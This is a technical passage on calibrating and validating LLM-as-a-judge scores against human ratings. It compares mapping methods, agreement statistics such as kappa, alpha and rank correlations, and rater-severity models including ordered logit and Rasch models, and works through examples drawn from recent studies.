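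The other two methods would reveal the problem. The fitted line would slope downwards, and isotonic regression would give every response the human average of 3.2. Morandi therefore recommends watching the slope. If it is probably below about 0.3, he would examine the judge's prompt instead of correcting its scores.

However, he describes the weakness of quantile matching incorrectly when he writes that it could turn a high judge score into a low corrected one. Its weakness is that it always keeps the judge's order, even when that order is wrong.

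Even with a reasonable judge, a developer can't match the human distribution and also minimise the error on individual items. If the corrected scores have the same mean and standard deviation σ as the human scores, and the correlation between them is r, the average squared error is 2σ²(1 − r). The best straight-line fit to the human scores has an error of σ²(1 − r²). When r is 0.5, the two errors are σ² and 0.75σ². Giving every response the human average also has an error of σ², so by this measure, scores that match the human distribution perfectly would be no better for individual responses than ignoring the judge.

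The line has smaller individual errors because its predictions are closer to the average. When the judge is only partly reliable, a response it graded 5 is probably good but not the best, so a prediction somewhat below 5 tends to be closer to the human grade. This also makes the predictions less spread out than real human grades, so their distribution looks wrong. A developer who wants to estimate what share of responses people would grade 1 or 2 needs a mapping that gives a realistic distribution, while one who uses the score to decide what to do with each response needs a mapping with small individual errors.

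### Using more than the judge's score

A mapping needs information besides the judge's score to change the judge's ranking. Maia Polo and colleagues add measurable features of the response, such as its length, to an ordered logit. They assume that the judge's latent score is the human latent score times a constant, plus an adjustment for each feature.

Fitting the model takes three steps. The first is to get the judge's probability for every grade. The second is to find the latent score and thresholds that best reproduce those probabilities. The third is to fit an ordered logit to the human grades, using the judge's latent score and the features as inputs. The fitted model gives a probability for each human grade.

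Suppose the judge's latent score for a response is 1, the constant is 1, and the judge subtracts 0.5 for each standard deviation of extra length. If the response is one standard deviation longer than average, its human latent score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. With thresholds at −2, −1, 0 and 2, the probability that a person gives it a 5 rises from 0.27 to 0.38. A response shorter than average with the same judge score would move down, so the two would no longer tie.

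Maia Polo and colleagues found that all six LLM judges they tested gave longer responses lower scores than people did. This contradicts the common view that LLM judges favour length. The researchers attribute the difference to earlier work having compared whole systems instead of individual responses. The estimates describe an association, so something else that tends to come with length could be the cause.

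They tested predictions using 20 to 320 human labels, without the features. The corrected probabilities were better than the judges' own on accuracy, calibration and cross-entropy, both for 1 to 5 ratings from BigGen Bench and for comparisons from Chatbot Arena. A version that ignores the order of the grades performed about as well. They prefer the ordinal version because it is simpler and has fewer parameters, which makes it easier to interpret.

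The main risk is that the model is wrong. All responses share one set of thresholds, and if these reproduced the two-peaked distribution from the start of the section, the interval for grade 3 would be so narrow that no response could have more than about a 5% chance of getting that grade. If the developer leaves out a feature that matters to the judge, the estimates for the other features may be misleading.

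LLM-Rubric makes fewer assumptions about shape. Hashemi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 nine questions about each conversation, covering overall satisfaction and qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citations. Their network takes the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave to all the possible answers and predicts how a particular person would answer, using some weights shared by all raters and others specific to each rater. They first trained it to predict all nine answers, then continued training on overall satisfaction alone.

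Their calibration set had 741 ratings of 250 simulated conversations. The network's predictions of overall satisfaction had a root-mean-square error of less than 0.5 on a scale of 1 to 4, about half that of the uncorrected judge. Most of the improvement came from the extra questions. With only the judge's answer about overall satisfaction as input, the network improved on the raw score but, in the researchers' words, "still works poorly".

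The rater-specific weights allow for differences in raters' severity, which a model of raters and systems can also estimate directly. But each person rated only about 31 conversations on average, which is little data for so many weights. Someone who didn't rate any of the conversations has no weights, so the developer has to decide whose opinion the score should represent.

### Choosing the calibration set

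All these methods assume that the calibration items resemble the ones the judge will grade later. Morandi adds that neither the judge nor the raters should change in the meantime. Updating the judge's model or prompt therefore means rescoring the calibration set with the new judge and fitting a new mapping, although the human grades can be reused.

Developers sometimes choose difficult items on purpose. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, used three language models to score diagnoses of patients at a South African hospital. They corrected the scores by isotonic regression, using 330 evaluations by panels of two specialists on a 1 to 5 scale. The panels reviewed 300 cases, including 161 that the researchers had picked because the hospital's and the models' diagnoses disagreed most.

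Disputed cases are useful for finding a judge's mistakes, but they can distort a mapping. If the judge is less accurate on them, a line fitted mostly to disputed cases will be too flat for ordinary ones. Bassett and colleagues report similar results with the disputed cases and the more random ones. A developer who oversamples difficult items can run the same check, or weight each item by how common its type is in practice.

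Different tasks may need separate mappings. Subasic and colleagues fitted one for each rated quality, such as coherence or relevance, and had the most trouble with BigGen Bench, where every item has its own grading instructions. A judge's 4 can mean something different under each set of instructions, and a single mapping has to average over those differences.

A calibration set for comparing two systems should include responses from both. Suppose the judge scores one system half a grade too high because it favours that system's writing style. A mapping based only on the judge's score will convert a 4 to the same value for both systems, so the favoured system will keep an undeserved advantage. The developer can detect this by calculating the average difference between mapped and human scores separately for each system.

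## Measuring how well a judge agrees with human raters

Once people and a judge have graded the same items, a developer can measure how closely they agree, usually with a single number such as a correlation, a kappa or an average error. These statistics treat the grades differently, so the choice of statistic can change which of two judges scores better.

### Two judges with the same squared error

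Suppose people grade 100 responses on a 5-point scale and give each of the grades 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 25 responses. Judge 1 always grades one point higher than people do. Judge 2 gives the human grade to 20 of the 25 responses at each grade, and on the other five it swaps 1 with 4 and 2 with 3.

| Statistic | Reading | Penalises a constant shift | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (exact agreement) | categorical | yes | 0% | 80% |
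| Cohen's kappa | categorical | yes | −0.23 | 0.73 |
| Spearman correlation | ordinal | no | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Kendall correlation (tau-b) | ordinal | no | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | ordinal | yes | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Pearson correlation | interval | no | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | interval | yes | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | interval | yes | 0.67 | 0.60 |
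| Mean squared error | interval | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two judges have the same mean squared error because Judge 1 is one grade off on all 100 responses, while Judge 2 is three grades off on ten and one grade off on another ten. Judge 2 does much better on accuracy and Cohen's kappa, but Judge 1 does better on every other statistic except squared error.

The second column is based on the recoding test, with the human and judge grades recoded in the same way. For example, if the developer codes the top grade as 7 instead of 5, Judge 1's quadratic-weighted kappa falls from 0.71 to 0.57, below Judge 2's 0.60.

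The third column matters just as much. Adding a point to all the judge's grades leaves a correlation unchanged, whereas kappa, alpha and squared error depend on how closely the grades themselves match the human ones. Judge 1's score drops from 1.00 with correlation to 0.71 with weighted kappa, which penalises the shift in its grades, and to −0.23 with plain kappa, which also gives no credit for being close.

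### Kappa, weighted kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the share of items on which the judge and the person give the same grade. P_e is the share expected if each kept the same grade frequencies but assigned the grades at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For Judge 2, P_e is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25, so kappa is 0.55/0.75 = 0.73. Judge 1 never matches, although chance alone would produce a match 19% of the time, so its kappa is negative.

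Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement its own penalty:

κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij p_ij / Σ w_ij p_i q_j.

Here p_ij is the share of items that people grade i and the judge grades j, p_i and q_j are the overall shares of those grades, and w_ij is the penalty. A penalty of 1 for every disagreement gives Cohen's kappa. Quadratic weights use (i − j)², which makes the numerator the mean squared error. The denominator is the squared error expected by chance, which equals the variance of the human grades plus the variance of the judge's grades plus the squared difference between their means.

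For Judge 1 this gives 1 − 1/(1.25 + 1.25 + 1) = 0.71, and for Judge 2 it gives 1 − 1/(1.25 + 1.25) = 0.60. The observed errors are equal, so Judge 1 leads only because its shift increases the disagreement expected by chance, which is a poor reason to prefer it. If the penalty is instead the absolute difference |i − j|, Judge 1 scores 0.33 and Judge 2 scores 0.68, so the choice of weights alone can reverse the ranking.

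Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average penalty between two grades of the same item, and D_e is the average penalty between any two grades in the whole pool. The interval version uses the squared difference between two grades as the penalty. For Judge 1, D_o is 1 and D_e is 3.015, so 1 − D_o/D_e is 0.67.

Ordinal alpha measures the distance between two grades by counting the pooled ratings between them, plus half the ratings at each of the two grades, and then squares that distance. With Judge 1's grades in the pool, 1 and 2 are 37.5 apart, while 2 and 3 are 50 apart. Ordinal alpha therefore still relies on step sizes, but it takes them from how often raters used each grade, so a different sample of responses would change them.

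Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of raters and missing grades, which makes it convenient for human panels. But *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that Krippendorff's conditions for using it require interchangeable raters. An LLM judge and human raters are not interchangeable, because the human grades are the reference for checking the judge.

Like alpha, kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on rater error. Judge 2 matches people 80% of the time and has a kappa of 0.73. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge of educator dialogues and discharge summaries that also reached 80% agreement, but with a kappa of 0.59. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 51% in that study, compared with 25% for Judge 2. Chance agreement is higher when one grade dominates. Kappas from samples with different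 mixes of grades are therefore hard to compare, even for the same judge.

### What researchers report

Recent studies use all three kinds of statistic. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as judges of whether an answer matched a reference answer. Three experts had graded each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. In the first step, 36 judges reached a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. The second step compared each judge's Cohen's kappa with the kappas among the experts, and 27 judges passed. Of these, 23 were within one standard deviation of the human average and four were above that range.

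Han and colleagues added the second step because a correlation can't detect a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. The reasoning is sound, but their results show little sign of such a judge. A judge like Judge 1 would have ranked near the top on correlation and then failed the kappa test. Instead, the 18 judges with the highest correlations were also the top 18 in the kappa test, and all nine judges that failed it ranked 19th or lower on correlation. The kappa test worked more like a slightly higher correlation cutoff here.

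The human baseline is also uncertain. Its standard deviation comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of experts. Han and colleagues list GPT-4.1, with a kappa of 0.792, as 0.41 standard deviations above the human average, even though human agreement averaged 0.801. They mention that the average varies with the model in the group, but their formula uses only the pairs of experts. Only five of the top-tier judges had a kappa above the human average of 0.801.

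Weighted kappa is a natural choice when small disagreements matter less than large ones. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) uses it to validate a judge that scores how much of a hidden equation a model has recovered. The five levels run from 0 for an unrelated formula to 1 for the complete structure. On 135 formulas, the judge gave the same level as a panel of five experts 66.7% of the time and was within one level 98.5% of the time. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.84, with a 95% interval of about ±0.05, and the experts' kappas with one another ranged from 0.74 to 0.90.

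Huang and colleagues argue that exact agreement understates the judge's reliability because it counts a one-level disagreement the same as a larger one. Their weighted kappa treats the levels as interval data, which adds no new assumption because the benchmark already assumes equal steps when it averages them. However, they chose formulas evenly across the judge's score levels, which spreads the levels out and tends to raise kappa. The figure may therefore be lower for the benchmark's natural mix, and they say that it describes only the validation sample.

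In healthcare, practice is more mixed. Li, Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies that used LLM judges and compared the results for three common measures:

| Measure | Studies compared | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation (10 Pearson, 3 Spearman) | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

The medians come from different tasks and judges, so they don't show that judges are better at matching labels than at ordering responses. The choice of human reference can affect measured agreement as much as the choice of statistic. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority on 51%.

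### When people disagree with one another

If human raters often disagree with one another, a low agreement score may be weak evidence of the judge's quality. Developers therefore compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, but this comparison can also be misleading.

Elangovan and colleagues split datasets by how much the human raters agreed. One dataset, MNLI, has about 10,000 sentence pairs, and five people labelled whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers ran the judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, repeatedly and compared its most common label with the human majority label.

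| Items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha, judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge seems to match people as well as they match one another across all items, but it falls well short on the items where people were unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that uncertain labels make judges falsely appear to approximate the human majority. They found the same pattern with random labels. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no item, a third label must match one of them, so a coin flip agrees with people better than they agree with each other on such items.

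Part of the pattern comes from how the data was split. The five people have an alpha of 1.00 because only items on which they all agreed were selected. A sixth person would probably disagree with them on some of these items, so the gap of 0.17 overstates how far the judge falls behind a typical person. The judge's results on these items are still useful, because its 11% error rate is hard to attribute to errors in the human ratings when all five people agreed.

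The comparison also favours the judge because it uses the majority label, which is less noisy than one person's label. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and each rater adds independent error with a variance of 1. Two raters correlate at 0.50, but one rater correlates at 0.61 with the average of three others. A judge only as good as one more rater would therefore appear to agree with humans better than they agree with each other.

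Comparing a judge with the experts' combined rating can make its agreement look closer to human level than it is. Elangovan and colleagues also used SummEval, in which three experts rated each of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5. For relevance, ordinal alpha among the experts was 0.40. Mistral Large nearly matched that against the experts' median, at 0.38, but reached only 0.30 against a single expert. The comparison in Huang and colleagues' benchmark has the same weakness, since it compares the judge with a panel's label but the experts with one another.

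Their results also include a milder version of Judge 1: Mistral Large, which got much of the order right when rating coherence but used too little of the scale. On summaries where the experts were unanimous, it had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with them but an ordinal alpha of only 0.35. Across all the summaries, it never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, while the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

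How a developer combines repeated grades can also change a rank correlation. On summaries that the experts all gave the same relevance score, Claude 3 Sonnet's Spearman correlation with the experts was 0.49 when the researchers used medians and 0.60 when they used means. The experts' mean and median are identical on these summaries, so the whole difference comes from averaging the judge's 20 samples, which produces fewer ties than taking their median.

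Elangovan and colleagues propose a statistic that uses every human rating instead of reducing them to one label. It groups items by their median human rating, measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions of human and judge ratings in each group, and averages the results. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no rating in common. The statistic suits tasks where raters' tastes legitimately differ.

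Elangovan and colleagues designed the divergence for ordered ratings, but it ignores order. Judge 1, which grades one point too high, gets the worst possible score of 1, and it would get the same score if it graded three points too high. Judge 2 gets 0.11. Errors on individual items can also cancel out within a group, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting the divergence alongside correlations for items with high and low human agreement.

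### Treating the judge as one more rater

A fairer comparison measures the judge and a human rater against the same people. The developer leaves out one rater, then checks whether the judge's ratings or that rater's are closer to the remaining raters' ratings.

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) developed this idea into a formal procedure that needs at least three raters. Suppose the raters grade a response 3, 3 and 4, and the judge gives it a 3. If the developer leaves out the third rater, the judge matches both remaining grades and the third rater matches neither, so the judge does better. If the developer leaves out the first rater instead, the judge and that rater each match one of the two remaining grades, so they tie.

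For each left-out rater, the test compares the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater with the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that rater if its share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a margin ε. The margin is there because a judge is cheaper than a person. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

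The margin can make the test lenient. Suppose the judge does better on 30% of items, the rater does better on 45%, and they tie on the rest. Counting ties for both, their shares are 0.55 and 0.70. With ε at 0.2, the judge would pass given enough items, even though the rater did better 1.5 times as often. A developer should therefore report both shares along with the verdict.

The test still requires a choice about how to read the ratings, because someone has to define "closer". Suppose the remaining raters give a response a 2 and a 4, the left-out rater gives it a 4 and the judge gives it a 3. The rater does better if closeness means exact matches, with one against none, but the judge does better if it means squared distance, with a total of 2 against the rater's 4. Under either definition, the test counts the items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, not the size of the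 judge's errors. A judge that was always one grade too high would therefore usually lose to a rater who made only occasional large errors.

### When more than one grade is defensible

Raters may also disagree because several grades seem reasonable. Suppose half of them give a response a 3 and half give it a 4. Each rater might think only their own grade is right, or they might all accept either grade and have picked one at random. The recorded grades are the same in both cases, but a judge that gives a 4 is wrong for half the raters in the first case and for none of them in the second.

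In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare forced choice, where a rater picks one option, with response sets, where a rater picks every reasonable option. They prove that a rater's response set can't be worked out from forced choices unless the options cover every possible set. A yes-or-no question would need a third option for "both are reasonable". On a 5-point scale, a developer could ask for the lowest and highest acceptable grades, which allows 15 ranges.

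Agreement measures can be misleadingly low when people and the judge resolve the same uncertainty differently. If people accept both 3 and 4 but tend to record the lower grade, while the judge tends to record the higher one, exact agreement could be close to zero without any real disagreement. This would be true of Judge 1 if people found the next grade up acceptable for every response, yet its kappa would still be −0.23.

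In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by exact-match statistics often led to a poor choice when people and judges leaned in opposite directions. They recommend comparing whole distributions of grades if only forced choices are available. Moving from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested. Decisions based on one rating per item differed from those of the whole simulated population on 30% of items.

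The researchers then compared five judges on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Raters could pick only one answer, so the researchers had to assume a probability, β, that someone who picked "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They counted a comment as toxic if at least half the raters would accept that label. The table shows how often the chosen judge made the same decision as the raters.

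| Assumed β | Judge chosen by exact agreement | Judge chosen by squared error on response sets | Best available judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

At β = 0.3, choosing a judge by exact agreement gives one about a third worse than the best, in line with the paper's headline figure of 34%. But the table also shows that when β is 0.2 or less, choosing by exact agreement gives the best judge, while choosing by squared error on response sets gives a bad one. Neither statistic is safe to use without knowing β, which nobody measured.

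The best judge at β = 0.4 was Mistral Small, which made the right decision only 6% of the time at β = 0. A judge that calls almost everything toxic would produce this pattern. With β at 0.4, a comment counts as toxic even if only a sixth of raters called it that, because 1/6 + 0.4 × 5/6 = 0.5. The study strongly supports asking raters which grades they would accept, at least on a sample of items, but gives weaker support for replacing exact agreement with any one statistic.

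### Ties between items

Kendall's correlation and other pairwise statistics are based on how often the judge orders each pair of items as people do. When the scale has few grades, many pairs tie. The 100 responses in the example form 4,950 pairs, and people gave both responses the same grade in 1,200 of them. Elangovan and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how well rank correlations handle so many ties.

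Two more judges show why this matters. The decimal judge gives each response its human grade plus a tiny random amount, so it never produces a tie. The two-grade judge gives a 2 to all responses people graded 1 or 2, and a 4 to all responses they graded 3 or 4.

| Judge | Correct order, all ties dropped | Kendall's tau-b | Correct, counting ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
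| Judge 2 | 84% | 0.60 | 73% |
| Decimal judge | 100% | 0.87 | 76% |
| Two-grade judge | 100% | 0.82 | 75% |

Dropping ties hides that the two-grade judge can't distinguish a 1 from a 2. Tau-b includes ties in its denominator, but this lowers the decimal judge's agreement score even when its ratings differ by too little to matter.

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, propose the measure in the last column for evaluating machine translation metrics. A pair counts as correct if the judge orders it as people do, or if both call it a tie. They also calibrate ties by treating two scores as equal if they differ by less than a chosen cutoff. A suitable cutoff would raise the decimal judge from 76% to 100%. It would not help the two-grade judge, which gives the same grade to some items that people rate differently. The developer should choose the cutoff on one set of items and test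 it on another.

This correction matters most when a developer compares a judge that outputs whole-number grades with one that averages the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. Without it, the comparison partly measures how often each judge produces ties.

### Choosing the statistic by the use

The two judges from the start of the section do differently at different jobs.

| Result | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
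|---|---|---|---|
| Mean grade | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Share graded 3 or higher | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Correct decisions with a cutoff of 3 | – | 75% | 80% |
| Correct decisions with the best cutoff | – | 100% | 80% |
| Gap between two systems whose human means differ by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

**To rank systems**, a developer should use a statistic that ignores a constant shift. Pearson fits if the systems are compared by mean grade, and a pairwise measure that counts ties fits if only the order of responses matters. Judge 1 is ideal as long as its shift is the same for every system. Judge 2 would also rank the systems correctly by mean grade given enough data, because its expected grade is 1 plus 0.6 times the human grade. But it shrinks every gap to 60%, so with grades this spread out it needs about 2.8 times as many responses to detect the same difference. If people have graded several systems,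 the most direct check is to compare their ranking of those systems with the judge's.

**To pass or reject responses at a threshold**, the developer should count the errors there, separating bad responses that pass from good ones that fail. Agreement elsewhere on the scale is irrelevant. At a cutoff of 3, Judge 1 wrongly passes all 25 responses that people graded 2, but raising the judge's cutoff to 4 removes every error. Judge 2 passes five responses that people graded 1, and changing its cutoff doesn't improve its results. The developer should choose each judge's cutoff on separate data before comparing judges. If raters often find more than one grade acceptable, the threshold should apply to the share of raters who would accept a passing grade.

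A developer who wants to report absolute levels, such as a mean grade or the share of responses that people would call good, needs a statistic that penalises a shift in the judge's grades. Quadratic-weighted kappa and interval alpha both do, but they still rank Judge 1 above Judge 2, because Judge 1's shift also raises the disagreement expected by chance. The developer should therefore also report the difference between the judge's mean and the human mean, or between their shares of good responses if the share is the result of interest. A mapping fitted to a calibration set can remove a constant shift like Judge 1's, and a model of raters and items can separate such bias from noise. Judge 2's correct mean is partly luck, because its errors cancel only when high and low grades are balanced. If people graded all of a system's responses 4, Judge 2's mean would be 3.4.

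## Modelling raters, items and systems together

A grade depends on both the response and the grader. An average combines the two effects, so a developer who compares systems by average grade may be measuring differences between graders instead. An ordinal model with an effect for each system and each grader can show which system is better and whether a grader is biased.

### A lenient judge and a strict judge

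Suppose a lenient judge grades system X and a strict judge grades system Y. We can use the ordered logit from earlier, with thresholds at −2, −1, 0 and 2. The lenient judge adds 1 to every latent value and the strict judge subtracts 1. The expected average grades are:

| System | Latent quality | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 3.83 | 2.55 |
| Y | 1 | 4.32 | 3.23 |

The developer has only two of the four averages, 3.83 for X and 3.23 for Y. X seems to lead by 0.60, although Y is one unit better on the latent scale.

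No model can correct this from those ratings alone, because they show only that the lenient judge scored X one unit higher than the strict judge scored Y. Y could be better and the judges very different in severity, or X could be better and the judges equally severe. Collecting more ratings in the same way won't show which explanation is right.

Some of the two judges' grades must be for the same system or the same responses. If the lenient judge also grades 100 of Y's responses, those grades should average about 4.32, above X's 3.83 from the same judge. The model can then estimate both Y's lead and the difference in severity between the judges. The standard error of Y's lead is about 0.19 at best. More grades of X from the lenient judge or of Y from the strict judge wouldn't reduce it much, because the comparison depends on those 100 grades. The comparison also assumes that the lenient judge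 doesn't favour either system, which the developer can test only by having the strict judge grade X too.

### Systems and graders in one model

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a model of this kind. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Their model is an ordered logit whose latent value is a sum of effects:

latent value = baseline + system + grader + item + interactions.

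An item is a question that the systems answer. The system effects show which system is better, and the grader effects show which graders are lenient or strict. A grader-system interaction shows whether a grader favours one system more than the grader's general leniency would explain, and a grader-item interaction shows whether graders differ on particular questions.

All their examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about real judges. In one, a fictional researcher and her LLM judge both grade two systems' answers to the same 50 questions from 1 to 10. In the fitted model, the judge grades lower than the researcher and system A is better, with both intervals excluding zero. In another, each of two judges seems to favour the system from its own model family, but the intervals partly overlap, so Dubois and colleagues call for more data.

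They suggest treating a grader effect as negligible if its whole interval lies between −0.18 and 0.18. But in their coding the coefficient is half the difference between the judge and the person, so the rule allows a difference of up to 0.36 units, or about a fifth of a grade in the example of X and Y.

**Partial pooling** helps when some graders have graded few responses. The model treats human graders' effects as draws from one normal distribution and LLM judges' effects as draws from another, each with an estimated mean and standard deviation. Suppose a judge's effect, estimated from its own grades alone, is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.6, and the distribution for judges has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The weight on the judge's own estimate is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.2, so the pooled estimate is 0.2. If the judge had ten times as many grades and its own estimate were still 1.0,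 the pooled estimate would be 0.71.

Pooling can't make up for having few graders. If severity has a standard deviation of 0.5 among both people and LLM judges, comparing three people with three judges gives a standard error of at least 0.41 for the difference in average severity between people and judges in general, however many responses they grade.

The priors matter most when the design is weak. Dubois and colleagues give the system and grader coefficients the same prior, with a standard deviation of 1. If nothing links the judges of X to the judges of Y, this prior splits the observed gap evenly between system and grader effects, so the model puts X ahead by 0.5. The 95% interval runs from −2.3 to 3.3 even with unlimited grades. Halving the prior standard deviation for graders raises X's estimated lead to 0.8. The developer can tell that the estimate comes from the prior only by the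 width of the interval.

### Low agreement from a constant shift

Dubois and colleagues also use the model to explain a low Krippendorff's alpha. In their simulation, two systems answer each of four questions 25 times, and every grader scores every answer. Alpha is below zero, which looks like serious disagreement.

They simulate new grades from the fitted model many times and calculate alpha for each set. The resulting range of values is also below zero. When they subtract each grader's effect from the latent values and simulate again, alpha is much higher. The interactions between grader and question are close to zero, so they conclude that the low alpha came from people consistently grading higher than the judges.

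A short calculation shows how large such a shift has to be. Suppose true quality has variance v, each of two raters adds error with variance e, and one rater grades d points higher than the other. With many items, interval alpha is

α = (2v − d²/2) / (2v + 2e + d²/2).

When v and e are both 1, alpha is 0.50 with no shift, 0 with a shift of 2 and −0.29 with a shift of 3. A shift alone makes alpha negative only if it exceeds twice the standard deviation of true quality.

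The model has an effect for each question, but it also needs one for each response before a developer uses the method on real data. Real answers to the same question vary in quality, and graders who notice this will agree more than the model predicts. Without response effects, simulated alpha would therefore be too low even if the grader effects were correct.

### What the thresholds show

In one simulated example from Dubois and colleagues, the gaps between neighbouring fitted thresholds range from 0.62 near the top to 1.82 further down. They suggest adding grades where the gaps are wide, because responses of noticeably different quality get the same grade there. Their table lists ten thresholds, although a scale from 1 to 10 has nine.

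The prior also affects these gaps. Its median gap is 0.91, with 95% of its probability between 0.64 and 1.39, so the gap of 1.82 must reflect the grades. But if raters seldom use a grade, its estimated width will stay close to 0.91, and the scale will look more evenly spaced than the evidence warrants. A developer who wants to test for equal steps should refit the model with a wider prior.

### The many-facet Rasch model

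The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, also separates quality from severity:

ln [P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold k.

Difficulty is a property of the question or rubric item, and severity is a property of the rater. If quality is 2, difficulty and severity are both 0.5 and the threshold is 0, the log-odds of grade k over the grade below it are 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 1, so grade k is about 2.7 times as likely. For a rater whose severity is one unit higher, the two grades are equally likely.

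The ordered logit compares all the grades above a threshold with all those below it, whereas the Rasch model compares only neighbouring grades. Thresholds in the ordered logit must be in order, because otherwise some grades would have negative probabilities. A Rasch threshold is the point where two neighbouring grades are equally likely, and these points can come in any order.

Take a three-grade scale and a response whose quality, difficulty and severity sum to 0.

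| Rasch thresholds | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 (in order) | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 1 and −1 (disordered) | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

With disordered thresholds, grade 2 isn't the most likely grade at any level of quality, which suggests that raters hardly use it or that it lacks a clear meaning. A better response still has a higher expected grade, so disordered thresholds don't mean that raters have confused the order of the grades. An ordered logit can represent the same probabilities with thresholds at −0.31 and 0.31, where the equivalent warning is the narrow interval for grade 2.

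The Rasch model and the ordered logit can also rank systems differently. In the Rasch model, if the same raters grade every response on the same items, a system's estimated quality depends only on the sum of its grades. Systems A and B from the section on averaging had mean grades of 3.90 and 3.84, so a Rasch model with shared thresholds ranks A first. An ordered logit with shared thresholds ranks B first, as the rank test did. Both models treat the grades as ordered, but they weigh B's many 5s against its many 1s and 2s differently.

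### Nine language models on a human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied the Rasch model to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people labelled 50,070 social media comments. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from its sentiment to whether it called for genocide. The corpus already had a Rasch scale based on the human answers. Nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the same questions about 5,990 of the comments.

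Sachdeva and Boudol first built a scale from the LLMs' answers alone. Its comment scores had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human scores. This supports the LLMs' ordering of the comments, but it doesn't show that the Rasch model beats averaging. Nearly every LLM answered every question, so adding up the recoded answers would rank the comments almost identically.

To compare the questions' difficulties, the human scale was shifted until the Sentiment question had the same position on the human and LLM scales. The easier questions then had similar spacing on both scales, but Dehumanize, Violence and Genocide were further apart on the LLM scale. More consistent raters stretch the whole log-odds scale, and a shift can't correct for that difference in units. However, the similar spacing of the easier questions suggests that a general stretch isn't the main reason for the wider gaps.

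The LLMs' thresholds were in order for some questions, but for Dehumanize, Violence and Genocide they had no consistent order. Agreement among the LLMs gave little sign of the problem:

| Question | LLM thresholds | Alpha among LLMs | Alpha among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | in order | 0.860 | 0.779 |
| Violence | disordered | 0.758 | 0.697 |
| Dehumanize | disordered | 0.723 | 0.553 |
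| Genocide | disordered | 0.547 | 0.640 |

Alpha can be high even when thresholds are disordered. If most comments either clearly call for violence or clearly don't, raters can agree well while seldom using the middle grades. The disorder isn't unique to LLMs, since the answers to these three questions were already reduced to two each in the human scale to improve its fit.

To measure severity, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median person, meaning they more readily gave answers that marked a comment as hateful. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18 and GPT-OSS 120B had −0.76. For the same comment and question, GPT-OSS's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were therefore about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's.

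A larger test with 33 models and 70 comments found that more capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52. The main text gives a p-value below 0.001, but the table of tests gives 0.0015. Both p-values are probably too low, because models from the same company aren't independent.

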